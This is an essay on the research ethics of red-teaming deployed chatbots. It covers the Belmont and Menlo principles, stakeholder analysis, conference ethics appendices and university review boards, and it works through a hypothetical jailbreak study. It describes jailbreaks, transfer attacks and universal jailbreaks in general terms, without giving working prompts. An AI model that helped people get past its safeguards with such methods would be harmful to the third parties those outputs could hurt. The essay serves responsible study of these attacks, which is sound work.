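# Research ethics for red-teaming that generates harmful content from deployed AI models

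## What this kind of red-teaming is and which ethical principles apply

In AI, red-teaming means testing a system by acting as an adversary who tries to make it behave harmfully. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reports that the US military used the term "red team" as early as the 1960s, when it modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour. AI companies red-team their own products, and outside researchers red-team deployed models, which are already available to users through a product or a programming interface. To find out whether a commercial chatbot will write hate speech, give self-harm advice or supply information about weapons, researchers ask it to, often thousands of times. Each successful attempt produces harmful text and teaches the researchers a method that other people could use. Research ethics for this work concerns what researchers owe to anyone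 the text or the method could hurt.

People disagree about what "red-teaming" covers. Feffer and colleagues reviewed six exercises, mostly run by companies, and the research literature, and found wide differences in purpose, in who did the testing and in what counted as success. A 2023 US executive order defined red-teaming as a structured search for flaws, often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with the developer. The Trump administration has since revoked that order, SecurityWeek reported. The definition fits a company's internal testing well, but an outside researcher who tests a chatbot while the public is using it may have neither a controlled environment nor the developer's collaboration. Much of the ethical difficulty comes from that.

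### The parts of a study

In a hypothetical study, a university team writes 600 harmful requests, words each one five ways and sends every version to four commercial chatbots, producing 12,000 outputs. The team pays six annotators to read the outputs and rate them as harmful or not.

The team first has to choose which categories of harm to test, and this choice limits what it can find. In some of the exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, red-teamers (the people who write or run the attacks) had little time and kept returning to one area of risk because harmful outputs were easy to get there. They may have left harder areas untested. The choice also determines what the team will have to store, and an archive of weapons instructions requires very different handling from an archive of insults.

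The team then needs requests, which it can write, generate with a language model or take from an existing collection. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its safeguards should refuse. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the plain harmful request from the attack, which changes that request or the system's settings to make the system more likely to comply. If one of the five phrasings in the hypothetical study is the plain request, the team can see how much the other four increase compliance.

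The team then collects the outputs and rates them. The six annotators could do all of the rating, a program could search the outputs for particular words, or a second language model could act as judge. Each method is a stand-in for checking whether an output meets a careful definition of harm. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that these stand-ins are often poor. They also note that most jailbreak studies equate refusal with safety, an assumption that other researchers increasingly question.

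The usual result is an attack success rate, the fraction of attacks that the judge counts as successful. This rate depends on whether the team counts outputs or requests. In the hypothetical study, each chatbot returns 3,000 outputs, one for each of five phrasings of 600 requests. Suppose the annotators mark 300 of one chatbot's outputs as harmful, and each comes from a different request. The success rate is 10% of outputs, but 50% of requests if a request counts as a success when any of its phrasings works. Both figures are correct, but it would be misleading to compare one team's rate per output with another team's rate per request. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this kind of mistake to judging two medical treatments by the three-year survival rate for one and the two-year rate for the other.

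Red-teaming used to be mainly a way of discovering what could go wrong. One harmful output is enough to show that a flaw exists, but a team that wants to measure a rate needs many. The ethical case for producing 12,000 outputs and asking six people to read them therefore depends on whether the rate measures something worth knowing.

### What changes when the model is deployed

A developer that tests a model before release controls nearly everything about the test, including its rules, and can fix flaws before customers encounter them. It can also give testers access that outsiders seldom have. Feffer and colleagues found that experts working with companies sometimes received versions of a model without its safety guardrails. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 98% of respondents from laboratories trying to build artificial general intelligence agreed that laboratories should commission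 outside red teams before deploying powerful models.

A researcher can also download a publicly released model and run it on a local machine. No company's service receives the requests and no other user shares the system, which removes some of the ethical problems but not all of them. The harmful text is just as harmful to the person who reads it. Researchers can also construct an attack on one model and then use it against another, which Chouldechova and colleagues call a transfer attack. A method developed entirely on a local machine may therefore work on a commercial chatbot.

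Red-teaming a deployed model sends requests to a live service that other people are using. The company's staff may have no way to tell a researcher's 3,000 harmful requests from a customer's. Until the developer fixes a flaw that the team finds, a malicious user could exploit it too. The researcher also accepted the service's terms when opening the account, and has much less authority over the setting than a hospital researcher who tests a drug in a clinic.

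Many researchers want to know how the chatbot that the public uses will behave, and they cannot find out by testing a local copy of the model. A chatbot's responses depend on the underlying model and on its configuration, including the developer's standing instructions and the settings that govern how it generates text. Outsiders usually cannot reproduce this configuration, so these researchers have to test the deployed chatbot itself. The case for testing a deployed model is weaker when a local copy could answer the research question.

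### From the Belmont Report to the Menlo Report

The principles that security researchers most often cite for such work come from medicine. The Nuremberg trials produced a code for judging physicians and scientists who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. In the United States, the Tuskegee study followed poor Black men with syphilis from 1932 until the public learned of it in 1972. The researchers wanted to observe the untreated disease, so they withheld effective treatment long after it had become generally available. Congress responded in 1974 with the National Research Act, which created a national commission to identify the basic ethical principles for research on human subjects.

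In *The Belmont Report* (1979), the commission set out three principles rather than detailed rules, because rules often fail to cover complicated situations and sometimes conflict. Respect for persons means treating people as capable of deciding for themselves, and protecting those who are not. Beneficence means avoiding harm, maximizing possible benefits and minimizing possible harms. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who receives its benefits. The commission noted that in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, research subjects were mostly poor ward patients, while private patients got the better care. The human-subjects regulations of the US Department of Health and Human Services are still based on these principles, and institutional review boards (IRBs), the committees that review human-subjects research at American universities and hospitals, refer to them.

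Computer-security researchers began to encounter cases that the commission had not had in mind. Around 2009 they were arguing over whether a researcher may infiltrate a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely, to study it. According to Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, the papers and informal debates from that dispute led to *The Menlo Report* (2012). A working group wrote the report with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), with David Dittrich and Erin Kenneally as lead authors. According to the report's publication record, the group released a draft for public comment in December 2011 and the final text in August 2012, which is why some later papers date the report to 2011.

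*Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research* (Bailey, Dittrich and Kenneally, 2013), the companion to the Menlo Report, uses the example of a blood sample to explain why the older framework was not enough. A medical researcher who wants a sample needs the subject in the room and a signature on a form. The study proceeds slowly enough for the researcher to notice a problem and stop, and the risk mostly stays with the few hundred or few thousand people who agreed to take part. A computing experiment can reach millions of machines in seconds. If it crashes them or exposes data, it harms people the researcher has never met and probably could not identify. Those people are not research subjects in the ordinary sense, so a review limited to research subjects may miss them. The Menlo working group therefore wanted researchers to consider whether an activity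 could harm humans, whatever their role in the study.

This reasoning applies only partly to red-teaming. The concern about speed applies directly. A script can send 12,000 requests before anyone has read the first hundred outputs, so a badly judged set of requests may run to the end unnoticed. Scale works differently than it did with botnets. The hypothetical team does not touch the computers or private data of millions of people, and on most days its requests will probably affect no other user. Many people could be affected later if an effective jailbreak becomes public, because everyone with an account can then try it. The people it harms will be third parties, which here means anyone affected who belongs to neither the research team nor the developer.

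DHS has marked the Menlo Report as archived and has offered no replacement or more current reference, according to Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Computer Security Research*. This weakens the report's official standing but has changed less in practice than one might expect. The report was always guidance; its companion states that it was never official DHS policy, and the working group recommended no particular means of enforcement. Its influence came from the researchers and conferences that adopted it, and they still use it. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025), a review of ethics reporting in research on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks, compares the 2026 requirements of security conferences and finds that all but two refer authors to Menlo, directly or indirectly. However, the archiving leaves researchers with a text that predates the era of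 commercial chatbots and no agency visibly responsible for revising it.

### The four principles in red-teaming

The working group kept Belmont's three principles, widened them, and added a fourth.

Respect for persons still calls for voluntary participation and informed consent, but the Menlo Report extends it to people who are affected by the research without being its targets. In red-teaming, annotators need to know what they will be reading before they agree to take part, and a real person named in a harmful request also has a stake in the study.

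Beneficence requires a systematic assessment of harms and benefits, including how malicious people might use the published results. It does not require a team to eliminate every risk, and the working group warned that trying to can suppress useful research. The hypothetical team must be able to explain why its study needs 600 requests when 60 might be enough, and why it needs the most dangerous categories.

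Justice requires choosing participants fairly and distributing burdens and benefits fairly. A team should not give the worst material to the lowest-paid annotators or those least able to refuse it. It should also consider who gains from the results. For example, a study that uses 600 requests in English may do little for people who use the same chatbots in other languages. The timing of disclosure also affects who benefits first. The working group observed that when researchers disclose a vulnerability openly, attackers may exploit it faster than defenders can repair it.

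The added principle, respect for law and public interest, covers legal due diligence, openness about methods and results, and researchers' accountability for their actions. The group argued that this had been implicit in beneficence and needed stating separately because computing research crosses many jurisdictions whose laws can conflict. Researchers should identify and respect the restrictions that apply to them, including contracts and acceptable-use policies, so a red-teamer has to read the chatbot's terms before sending anything. If the applicable laws conflict with each other or with the public interest, researchers need an ethically defensible justification and must be ready to accept the consequences.

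These principles can conflict within a single study. Openness about methods is a reason to publish the successful phrasings so that others can check the result, while beneficence may be a reason to withhold them. The working group did not rank the principles, but it wrote that researchers should make data and results available responsibly, in line with the balance of risks and benefits. How much openness is right therefore depends partly on beneficence, though the working group did not specify how much a team should publish.

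### Reasoning from outcomes and reasoning from rights

People who accept the same ethical principles can still disagree about a study because they reason in different ways. Outcome-based (consequentialist) reasoning compares the benefits and harms of each option and favours the one with the best balance. Rights-based (deontological) reasoning starts from duties and from what each person is entitled to, such as privacy or a say in what happens to them. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (Kohno, Acar and Loh, 2023) describes an invented case in which the two conflict. Researchers find a security flaw in a medical implant that nobody can repair because the manufacturer has gone out of business. The case stipulates that nobody will ever exploit the flaw. Telling the patients respects their right to know, but it may frighten some of them into having a useful implant removed,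 so on outcomes alone the researchers should stay silent.

Belmont and Menlo include both ways of thinking. The ethics guidelines that the computing association USENIX set for its 2025 security conference link weighing harms against benefits to beneficence, and avoiding rights violations to respect for persons. Under either approach, a team first has to identify who could gain or lose, which *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) treats as the common starting point.

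The same disagreement can arise in the hypothetical study. Suppose twenty of the 600 requests ask for abusive messages about a real private individual. Using a real name makes the test more realistic, the outputs stay on an encrypted drive, and the individual never hears of them. Someone who looks at outcomes may see very little harm, but someone who thinks about rights will object that this person never agreed to be the target of an abuse experiment, and that keeping it secret doesn't change that. Using an invented name seems better here because it would remove most of the conflict, though the test would be somewhat less realistic.

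Kohno and colleagues describe conference reviewers who argue over whether a paper was ethical without noticing that some are weighing consequences while others are defending rights. They hope naming the two approaches will help. They also warn researchers against picking whichever approach supports a project they have already decided to do, and argue that a team has to accept that some projects should not be done.

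## Listing who may be harmed and deciding whether to proceed

In a stakeholder analysis, a team lists the people and organisations that its study could affect, works out how each could gain or lose, looks for ways to reduce the losses and gives reasons for its decision. USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) made this analysis standard for papers submitted to its 2026 security conference, though authors could use a different approach if they justified it. Every paper had to include an ethics appendix of up to one page, and the chairs could reject a paper without full review if the appendix was missing or inadequate.

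The appendix has to name the stakeholders, including companies, the research team and society at large, and describe how both the research and its publication could affect each of them. USENIX suggests starting from the four Menlo principles and distinguishes tangible harms, such as losing money or having to read disturbing text, from rights violations. A rights violation can happen without any tangible harm, for example when a researcher reads private data and the owner never finds out. The authors then describe what they did to reduce the harms, which harms remain, why they decided to do the research and, separately, why they decided to publish it.

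USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) loosened the rule in July 2026, making the appendix optional for the 2027 conference, though still strongly encouraged. The organisers expect studies that use established methods to need little ethical analysis, and want authors to focus their effort on new or substantial risks. Reviewers will still evaluate the ethics of every paper and can reject one on ethical grounds. The organisers still refer authors to the 2026 guidelines, as does the 2026 paper template of ACM CCS, another leading security conference. The hypothetical team should do the full analysis because, although red-teaming is now an established method, a study that produces 12,000 outputs and pays people to read them carries a substantial risk.

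### Finding the stakeholders

*A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* defines stakeholders broadly, as the people and organisations that have some influence over a system or over the research on it, or that either one could help or harm. Direct stakeholders, such as the annotators and the companies' staff, take part in the research or deal with it. Indirect stakeholders feel the consequences without any contact with the team. For example, someone might receive threats that a former partner generated using a jailbreak published a year earlier.

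According to the guide, a study's subject determines whom it puts at risk, and its method determines how. If the hypothetical team includes requests about self-harm, people in crisis become stakeholders. If it hires annotators to rate the outputs instead of using a program, six people have to read them.

The guide also lists adversaries, meaning people who might misuse the results. The team owes them no protection, but listing them makes the team consider what an attacker would do with the paper.

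Kohno and colleagues propose a more systematic procedure called ethics modeling. For each stakeholder, the team lists the assets that the team's decisions could affect, such as health, privacy or reputation. It then records how each possible decision would benefit or harm each asset, along with any rights the decision would support or violate. The team does this twice, first assuming that no adversary appears and then assuming that one does.

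If a team asks a model for abusive messages about a real private individual, that person suffers no tangible harm as long as the outputs stay private. But if someone steals the team's drive and posts its contents, the same outputs could ruin the person's reputation.

Neither USENIX nor the guide lists the tested model as a stakeholder. Some philosophers and AI researchers think it might be one, because thousands of abusive requests could harm a model that was able to suffer. Nobody has established that any current chatbot has experiences, and a chatbot's statements about this are weak evidence because it learned to write from text in which people describe their experiences. It is also unclear whether the stakeholder would be the model or each separate conversation. A team that takes the possibility seriously can send only the requests it needs, which it should do anyway for the annotators'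 sake.

### The analysis for the hypothetical study

The table below applies these steps to the hypothetical study as it stands before the team sends its first request, when the team can still change the design.

| Stakeholder | Tangible harm | Right or duty at stake | Mitigation | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | Distress from reading thousands of harmful outputs | Informed consent and freedom to stop (respect for persons); fair sharing of the worst material (justice) | Describe the material before hiring; let annotators skip items or leave without losing pay | Some distress, which nobody can fully predict |
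| Red-teamers | Distress from writing the requests; loss of accounts; legal trouble | Junior members' freedom to refuse (respect for persons) | Let members choose their categories; check the terms and the law first | A company may still close the accounts |
| Developers | Computing costs; staff time spent on 3,000 suspicious requests per chatbot; bad publicity | Contracts and terms of use (respect for law and public interest) | Send no more requests than necessary; report flaws privately before publishing | Bad publicity from accurate results |
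| Other users | Slower service, though this is unlikely at such a volume | Use of the service without disturbance from an experiment they never agreed to (respect for persons) | Spread the requests over several days; stop if errors appear | A very small risk of disruption |
| People or groups depicted | Humiliation or harassment if the outputs leak | Privacy and dignity (respect for persons) | Invent names; encrypt the outputs; quote none of them in the paper | Hate-speech tests still have to name real groups |
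| Likely victims of misuse | Harassment, fraud or injury by someone who copies a successful phrasing | Protection from risks that mainly benefit others (justice); avoidance of harm (beneficence) | Withhold successful phrasings; drop the most dangerous categories | Attackers may find the phrasings themselves |
| Society | False alarm or false reassurance if the measurement is poor | Honest and open reporting (respect for law and public interest) | Explain what the success rate covers and how the team measured it | Others may still quote the rate out of context |

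Some of these harms depend on decisions that the team may not have considered ethical ones. If the six annotators divide the outputs among themselves, each reads 2,000. Collecting three independent ratings of every output would make the results more reliable, but each annotator would then read 6,000. The team could instead collect three ratings for a tenth of the outputs and one for the rest. Each annotator would then read 2,400, and the team could still check how often annotators agree.

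The harms in the last column do not all count equally against the study. A developer may lose customers if the team shows that its chatbot is unsafe, but the team could prevent this only by hiding a true result. The team does owe the developer an accurate test and a chance to respond. Harm to the likely victims of misuse counts much more, because it could be the worst in the table and most of them will never hear of the study. If the column were empty, a reader should suspect that the team had overlooked something, since it is hard to see how a study of this kind could remove every risk.

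### Judging the benefit

The team has to weigh these harms against the study's likely benefits. If earlier papers have already shown that one of the five phrasings gets past the safeguards of all four chatbots, showing it again adds little. USENIX warns that an experiment whose benefits once outweighed its harms may no longer be justified, partly because people already know the earlier results.

Repeating a test can still be worthwhile because it might show that a developer's fix has failed or that the original result was wrong. The 2026 conference invited replication papers, which verify, refute or refine earlier findings, but USENIX will not accept them as a separate type of submission in 2027.

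A team that wants to measure a success rate also has to decide how many requests it needs. If about half of the requests succeed, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n),

where n is the number of requests. With 60 requests, the margin is about 13 percentage points in either direction. With 600, it is about 4. The formula assumes that the requests are a random sample of the kind the team wants to study. Requests that researchers write themselves rarely are, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

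Sixty requests would be enough to find out whether a fix has cut the success rate from 50% to 10%. If the team wants to rank four chatbots whose rates differ by only two or three points, even 600 may be too few. The team would then have produced ten times as much harmful text without getting a reliable ranking.

A result is also worth more if someone can act on it. A developer can retrain a model or add a filter, and a school choosing a chatbot can pick a safer one. The result matters much less if the developer plans to withdraw the model next month, unless the model's successor has the same weakness. Results from testing commercial chatbots are usually easier to act on than those in the medical-implant case, because each chatbot has a developer who can change it. The team should still say who would do what with its results, because "raising awareness" is a weak benefit if the team cannot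 name anyone who would act differently.

When the team considers the harm from publishing, it should count only the harm that publication would add. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone will use a weakness to hurt another person within a year even if the team doesn't publish, because attackers may find the weakness themselves. If publication raises the chance to 25%, it adds five percentage points of risk. If publication leads the developers to fix the weakness quickly and the chance falls to 10%, it reduces the risk by ten points.

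A team will rarely have good figures for these likelihoods. Kohno and colleagues point out that researchers often don't know whether attackers have already found a weakness. Attackers who have found it may still become more willing to use it once it is public. USENIX therefore encourages authors to state and justify their assumptions about these likelihoods. A team could say that it expects attackers to find a phrasing on their own because people already discuss similar ones online. A reviewer can then question that assumption.

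### When outcomes and rights disagree

Even a team with good estimates may reach different conclusions depending on how it reasons. Kohno and colleagues describe a company whose AI system matches applicants with jobs. Many people suspect the system of racial and gender bias. Thieves steal the company's records, including the applications and the AI model, and post them online. Many applicants then ask for every copy to be permanently deleted. The public copies disappear, but a research group still has one and wants to use it to test the system for bias.

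Outcome-based reasoning favours studying the data. The theft has already harmed the applicants, the researchers would publish nothing that identified them, and a fairer system could help many more people. Rights-based reasoning counts against studying it. The applicants did not lose their right to privacy when the thieves published their records, and they have asked for the records to be deleted. The researchers would be using the applicants only as a means of helping others, and could not ask for their consent without using the stolen data to find them.

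A red team could face a similar choice. Suppose thieves post thousands of real conversations with one of the four chatbots, including messages from people who were thinking of harming themselves. Those people ask everyone to delete the conversations. The team has a copy and could replace 100 of its invented requests with real messages.

If only outcomes matter, the case for using real messages from people in crisis is strong. People in crisis may write less directly than researchers imagine, so real messages could show much better than invented ones how the chatbot responds to someone in danger. The team would keep the messages private, and the developer could use the results to protect other users. But the people who wrote these messages did so in confidence and have refused to let the team use them.

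Kohno and colleagues designed their cases to allow only two options, but they stress that real researchers usually have more. This team could ask volunteers to donate their own conversations, or ask crisis counsellors to write requests based on their experience. Either would preserve much of the realism without overriding anyone's refusal, so the team should try them even if they take months longer. If neither worked, the disagreement would return, but respecting the refusal would still seem better because the team could accept a less realistic test, while overriding the refusal would be an intrusion it could not undo.

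Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023) report in *Computer Security Research, Moral Dilemmas, and Ethical Frameworks* that opinions were split in their informal poll on the medical-implant case. Authors therefore cannot assume that reviewers will share their view, and they need to record how they reached it. USENIX asks authors whose analyses conflict to explain how and why they chose one course, even if some principles supported another. Kohno and colleagues recommend publishing the reasoning under both approaches and encourage researchers to list any interests of their own in the decision.

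For the leaked conversations, the authors could write that there was an outcome-based case for using the messages, but that they gave priority to the request for deletion. They would also explain why they had assumed that the counsellors' requests were similar enough to real ones. If two members of the team needed the paper to finish their doctorates, they would mention that too, even though it might have tempted them towards the option they rejected.

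### Deciding whether to run the study and whether to publish it

USENIX asks for separate reasons for running a study and for publishing it. This separation is useful partly because the annotators bear the burden while the study runs, but publication creates most of the risk of misuse. Suppose the hypothetical team discovers that one phrasing works for nearly every request on all four chatbots. By then the annotators have already read the outputs, and publishing the phrasing would not make up for that. The team could publish the success rates without the phrasing, or wait until the developers have fixed the flaw.

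If the team can foresee that it would have to keep its most important result secret, it should ask before the study begins whether a private report to the developers would be enough to justify the annotators' work.

USENIX agrees with Kohno and colleagues that some studies should not be done, and expects reviewers to accept this. But in many cases a team can drop just part of a study. For experiments on live services, the organisers expect researchers to consider smaller experiments and alternative methods, even if those methods are harder. Suppose 40 of the 600 requests ask for instructions for making chemical weapons, and nobody on the team knows enough chemistry to judge whether the answers are accurate. The team would be creating potentially dangerous text without being able to measure the danger. It should drop those requests, which would leave 560 requests and 11,200 outputs.

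The opposite argument is that leaving a flaw unexamined also harms people. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) applies computer security norms to language model research and argues that researchers must weigh the harm of abandoning a study as well as the harm of doing it. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* goes further and warns that ethics rules must not discourage research on real threats. Criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers do not answer to ethics boards, so defenders could fall further behind if researchers stopped looking for weaknesses. The guide also recommends that reviewers focus on harms to real stakeholders instead of exaggerated hypothetical ones.

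This argument deserves a lot of weight in some cases. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice to people in crisis, it will probably keep doing so until someone notices, so those people have a stake in whether the team tests it. But almost any study would pass if researchers only had to assert that attackers were ahead of them. The argument is much stronger when the team can say who is at risk now and why a safer study would not find the problem.

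Careful design can sometimes make a risky study acceptable. Lent and colleagues give the example of researchers who scanned Ukrainian critical infrastructure during the war with Russia. An accident could have disrupted systems that civilians depended on. The researchers designed the scans to avoid interrupting traffic, let users opt out and protected the sensitive data they found. They also worked with a non-governmental organisation to inform the Ukrainian authorities before publishing.

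USENIX calls it unethical to foresee a harm, go ahead anyway and then explain in the paper how future researchers might avoid it. If a team discovers an unexpected harm after the study, USENIX wants the team to take responsibility, document what happened and describe what it has done to remedy the harm. Reviewers may still reject the paper.

### Signs of a poor analysis

Researchers do not always use the analysis to make a decision. Hantke and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the security research community about ethics at conferences. More than half said that writing an ethics section helped them reflect on their work, and participants also spoke well of stakeholder analysis. But two junior researchers described copying text from other papers or having a language model write the section, though the sample is too small to show how common this is.

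Using a language model does not by itself make the analysis poor. According to a note in the guide, ChatGPT wrote much of the guide's first draft, which the human authors then revised. Writing the section after the study is over is a problem, because by then it cannot change what the researchers did. USENIX also warns against arguing backwards from a decision, and suggests asking how someone outside the project would judge it. Another useful test is whether the analysis changed the study, since a team that did it in time can often point to requests it dropped or a test it made smaller. Conference reviewers normally see a study only when it is finished, so they cannot provide this early check.

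An ethics analysis can be poor because it considers only one stakeholder. In 2025, USENIX told authors to look beyond the most obvious one, which in red-teaming is usually the developer. A weak ethics section may report only that the team notified the developers, leaving out the annotators, who may have spent weeks reading the outputs.

A well-known case from software security shows how easily researchers can overlook people their work may affect. A team submitted deliberately flawed code to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, to see whether the project would accept it. According to Kohno and colleagues, neither the researchers nor their institutional review board recognised that the experiment involved human subjects. The maintainers who reviewed the code had not agreed to take part. The researchers eventually withdrew the paper.

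Authors may also defend a study by citing earlier papers that used the same method. USENIX does not consider this sufficient justification, because small differences between studies can matter and circumstances can change, within months in the case of chatbots. An older model might have given a vague or useless answer to a request for weapons instructions, while a newer one might answer accurately. A team that copied the old requests and ethics section would then be running a more dangerous experiment than the one it cited.

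## What university ethics boards review and what they leave out

A university ethics board can review a study before it starts, when the team can still change it. But a US board first has to decide whether the study falls under its authority. Red-teaming often does not, even if it produces thousands of dangerous outputs, because the board's job is to protect the people researchers study.

### How a US board decides

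American boards follow the Common Rule, the federal policy on human-subjects research that a federal agency conducts, funds or regulates. The current text is in *Protection of Human Subjects* on eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. Sri Ramulu and colleagues note that American universities generally require board approval for other human-subjects research too.

The board first decides whether the project is research, which section 46.102 defines as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". The hypothetical study qualifies because the team wants to publish success rates for four widely used chatbots. A company's testing of its own chatbot may fall outside the definition if the only purpose is to fix the chatbot.

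The board then checks whether the study has human subjects, because without them it has nothing to review. Under the same section, a human subject is "a living individual about whom" a researcher obtains information by interacting with the person or changing something in their surroundings, and then uses or analyses that information. A person is also a human subject if the researcher obtains or generates private information that can readily identify them, even without contact.

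A study with human subjects may still be exempt under section 46.104. One exempt category covers many surveys and interviews. Another covers "benign behavioral interventions", such as playing an online game, with adults who agree in advance. These interventions must be brief, harmless and painless, and the researcher must have no reason to expect that participants will find them offensive or embarrassing. Both categories also have conditions that protect participants' identities or limit the harm if their answers become known.

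Researchers have an interest in finding their own work exempt. Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022), in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, write that only a board can certify an exemption. But the paragraph they cite explicitly requires board review only for certain exemptions, so who can decide the others depends partly on the university's own procedures. A team can avoid ruling on its own work by asking the board even when it isn't required to.

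Section 46.111 sets the conditions for approving a study that is not exempt. The team must minimise the risks to subjects, choose subjects fairly, seek their informed consent and protect their privacy. The risks must also be reasonable in relation to the benefits and the importance of the knowledge. But "the IRB should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained" when it weighs those risks.

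### Applying the test to red-teaming

If the hypothetical team queries the four chatbots and uses a program to rate the outputs, the study has no human subjects, because the outputs are information about chatbots. Researchers may reach this conclusion without consulting a board. The checklist for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, includes a question about board approval. *RedRFT* (2025), a benchmark for automated red-teaming, answers "NA" because the work involves no human-subjects research.

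That conclusion can change if the study uses real people's data. If the team gets a chatbot to reveal somebody's medical records, that person becomes a human subject, even without speaking to the team. The leaked conversations with people in crisis, which the team considered using as requests, are harder to classify. They may contain identifiable private information, but section 46.104 exempts research on such information when it is publicly available, and thieves have posted the conversations online. The team could claim the exemption based on its wording alone, though a board might refuse to apply it to stolen data.

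Once the team hires its six annotators, whether they count as human subjects depends on whether the information it collects is about them. The team interacts with the annotators and uses their ratings, but the ratings describe the model's outputs. Kaushik and colleagues distinguish information about a worker from information that only comes from one, and argue that people who only label material are not human subjects. Researchers often do the same labelling themselves without being considered subjects. If supplying information to a project were enough to make someone a subject, everyone on a research team would be one.

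University ethics boards disagree about what counts as human-subjects research. Kaushik and colleagues compare two policies from 2022. Whittier College's board said that interviews about things, products or policies might not count. Loyola University's board counted any project that collected data by interacting with participants, for example through assessments or surveys, and would publish those data. Loyola's board would probably classify the same six annotators as human subjects, while Whittier's would probably treat them as workers.

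Many papers do not mention a board. Kaushik and colleagues cite a count of 703 language-technology papers from 2015 to 2020 that used crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Only 14, about 2%, described a board's review or exemption. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark of how AI agents plan experiments, had two unpaid labmates assess model outputs and treated formal review as unnecessary. That may well have been right, but a red team should be slower to decide this for itself, because reading abuse is more unpleasant than reading experiment plans and a labmate may find it hard to refuse.

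Kaushik and colleagues want employment law and workplace-safety rules to protect workers who are not research subjects. This is a sensible way to classify them, but those rules may do little for an annotator who works from home in another country and is paid by the task. The research team still has to look after its annotators, whatever the board decides.

Annotators can also become research subjects partway through a study. Comparing their ratings to see how often they agree is mainly a way to check that the ratings are reliable. But if the team starts asking whether older annotators find threats less harmful than younger ones do, it is analysing information about the annotators and should go back to the board.

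Some studies examine the attackers themselves. If the team hires 200 crowdworkers to attack the chatbots, trains half of them and compares the results, the workers are clearly human subjects. Kaushik and colleagues describe a similar experiment in which one group wrote ordinary questions for 15 cents each, while another earned 15 cents more for each question that fooled a model. They then analysed how the two sets of questions differed. An exemption for benign interventions seems unlikely if the crowdworkers must write hate speech, since many people would find that offensive.

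In other cases, it is less clear whether crowdworkers are human subjects. In one project that Kaushik and colleagues discuss, workers tried to draw unsafe responses from a chatbot so that researchers could train safer chatbots. The workers may not have been human subjects, because the study was about the chatbot. But the researchers also sorted the workers' messages by type of offensive language. Someone could use such data to infer which workers were most inclined to use each type, or most skilled at using it.

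Under some universities' policies, research on red-teaming workers can avoid ethics review if two teams divide it. One team collects the attacks and releases them with anonymous worker numbers, and the other analyses the workers. Neither project needs review, although a single team doing both would. Kaushik and colleagues propose extending the definition of a human subject to cover people whose information researchers collect through interaction and then release. They also want boards to consider related studies together, because a team could otherwise split its own work into two applications.

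A study that shows chatbot-written material to participants falls most clearly within a board's responsibility, because the team changes what people see and records how they respond. For example, 300 volunteers might read persuasive falsehoods and then report what they believe. Short, harmless texts might qualify for the exemption, but hate speech probably would not. If the team conceals the study's purpose, the exemption applies only when participants have agreed in advance to be misled or kept unaware.

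A board could therefore spend weeks reviewing a study in which volunteers read offensive text, while another team at the same university needs no approval for a study that finds a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests.

### Why misuse falls outside review

Section 46.111 concerns risks to research subjects, and someone whom an attacker threatens using a published phrasing was never a subject of the study. Even if the victim were one of the annotators, the instruction to disregard the long-range effects of applying research knowledge would still be an obstacle, because the threats would come from someone using the study's findings.

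A team might argue that misuse is not "long-range" when an attacker can copy a phrasing on the day of publication, since the regulation's example is an effect on public policy, which is usually much slower. This argument could matter for the annotator, but not for the many victims who are not research subjects. The instruction to disregard long-range effects also makes the board's comparison lopsided, because the board weighs the importance of the knowledge but leaves out much of the harm people might do with it.

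There is a reasonable case for not letting boards reject a study because of what other people might do with the results. A board with that power could also block research whose conclusions it disliked, and few boards are well placed to predict such effects. But most universities have nobody else to assess them. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, report that many boards decline to review AI research that does not directly involve human subjects, even when it could harm society.

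*Boundaries Between Research Ethics and Ethical Research Use in Artificial Intelligence Health Research* (Samuel, Chubb and Derrick, 2021) reports interviews with 18 researchers working on AI and population health in the UK and Canada. Like ethics boards, these researchers separated the ethics of their research from its effects on society. The boards' narrow remit may have encouraged this, though interviews cannot establish the cause.

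### The "hypocrite commits" case

The Linux kernel experiment that Kohno and colleagues discuss took place in August 2020, when researchers at the University of Minnesota sent the project patches, or proposed changes to its code. Each flawed patch would appear to fix a minor problem while introducing a hard-to-notice bug. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, who wrote the resulting paper, called these patches "hypocrite commits".

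The program committee of IEEE S&P (2021), the security conference that accepted the paper, later reported that the researchers had sent five patches from two anonymous Gmail addresses. One was unrelated to the study and was sent by accident. Another was valid, and the maintainers accepted it. The other three contained bugs, and the maintainers rejected them, though not necessarily because they had noticed the bugs.

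The researchers wrote in an open letter that they had not asked for permission because the maintainers would then have been looking for the flawed patches. The kernel maintainer Greg KH (2021) quoted the letter in full in *Re: An open letter to the Linux community*.

Four conference reviewers gave the paper scores that put it in the top 5% of submissions. One briefly mentioned a possible ethical concern, but nobody pursued it. In November 2020 the authors posted the abstract on Twitter, and several people objected that the study had experimented on people. The conference chairs asked the authors to consult their university's ethics board. The board determined that the study was not human-subjects research, and the conference kept the paper.

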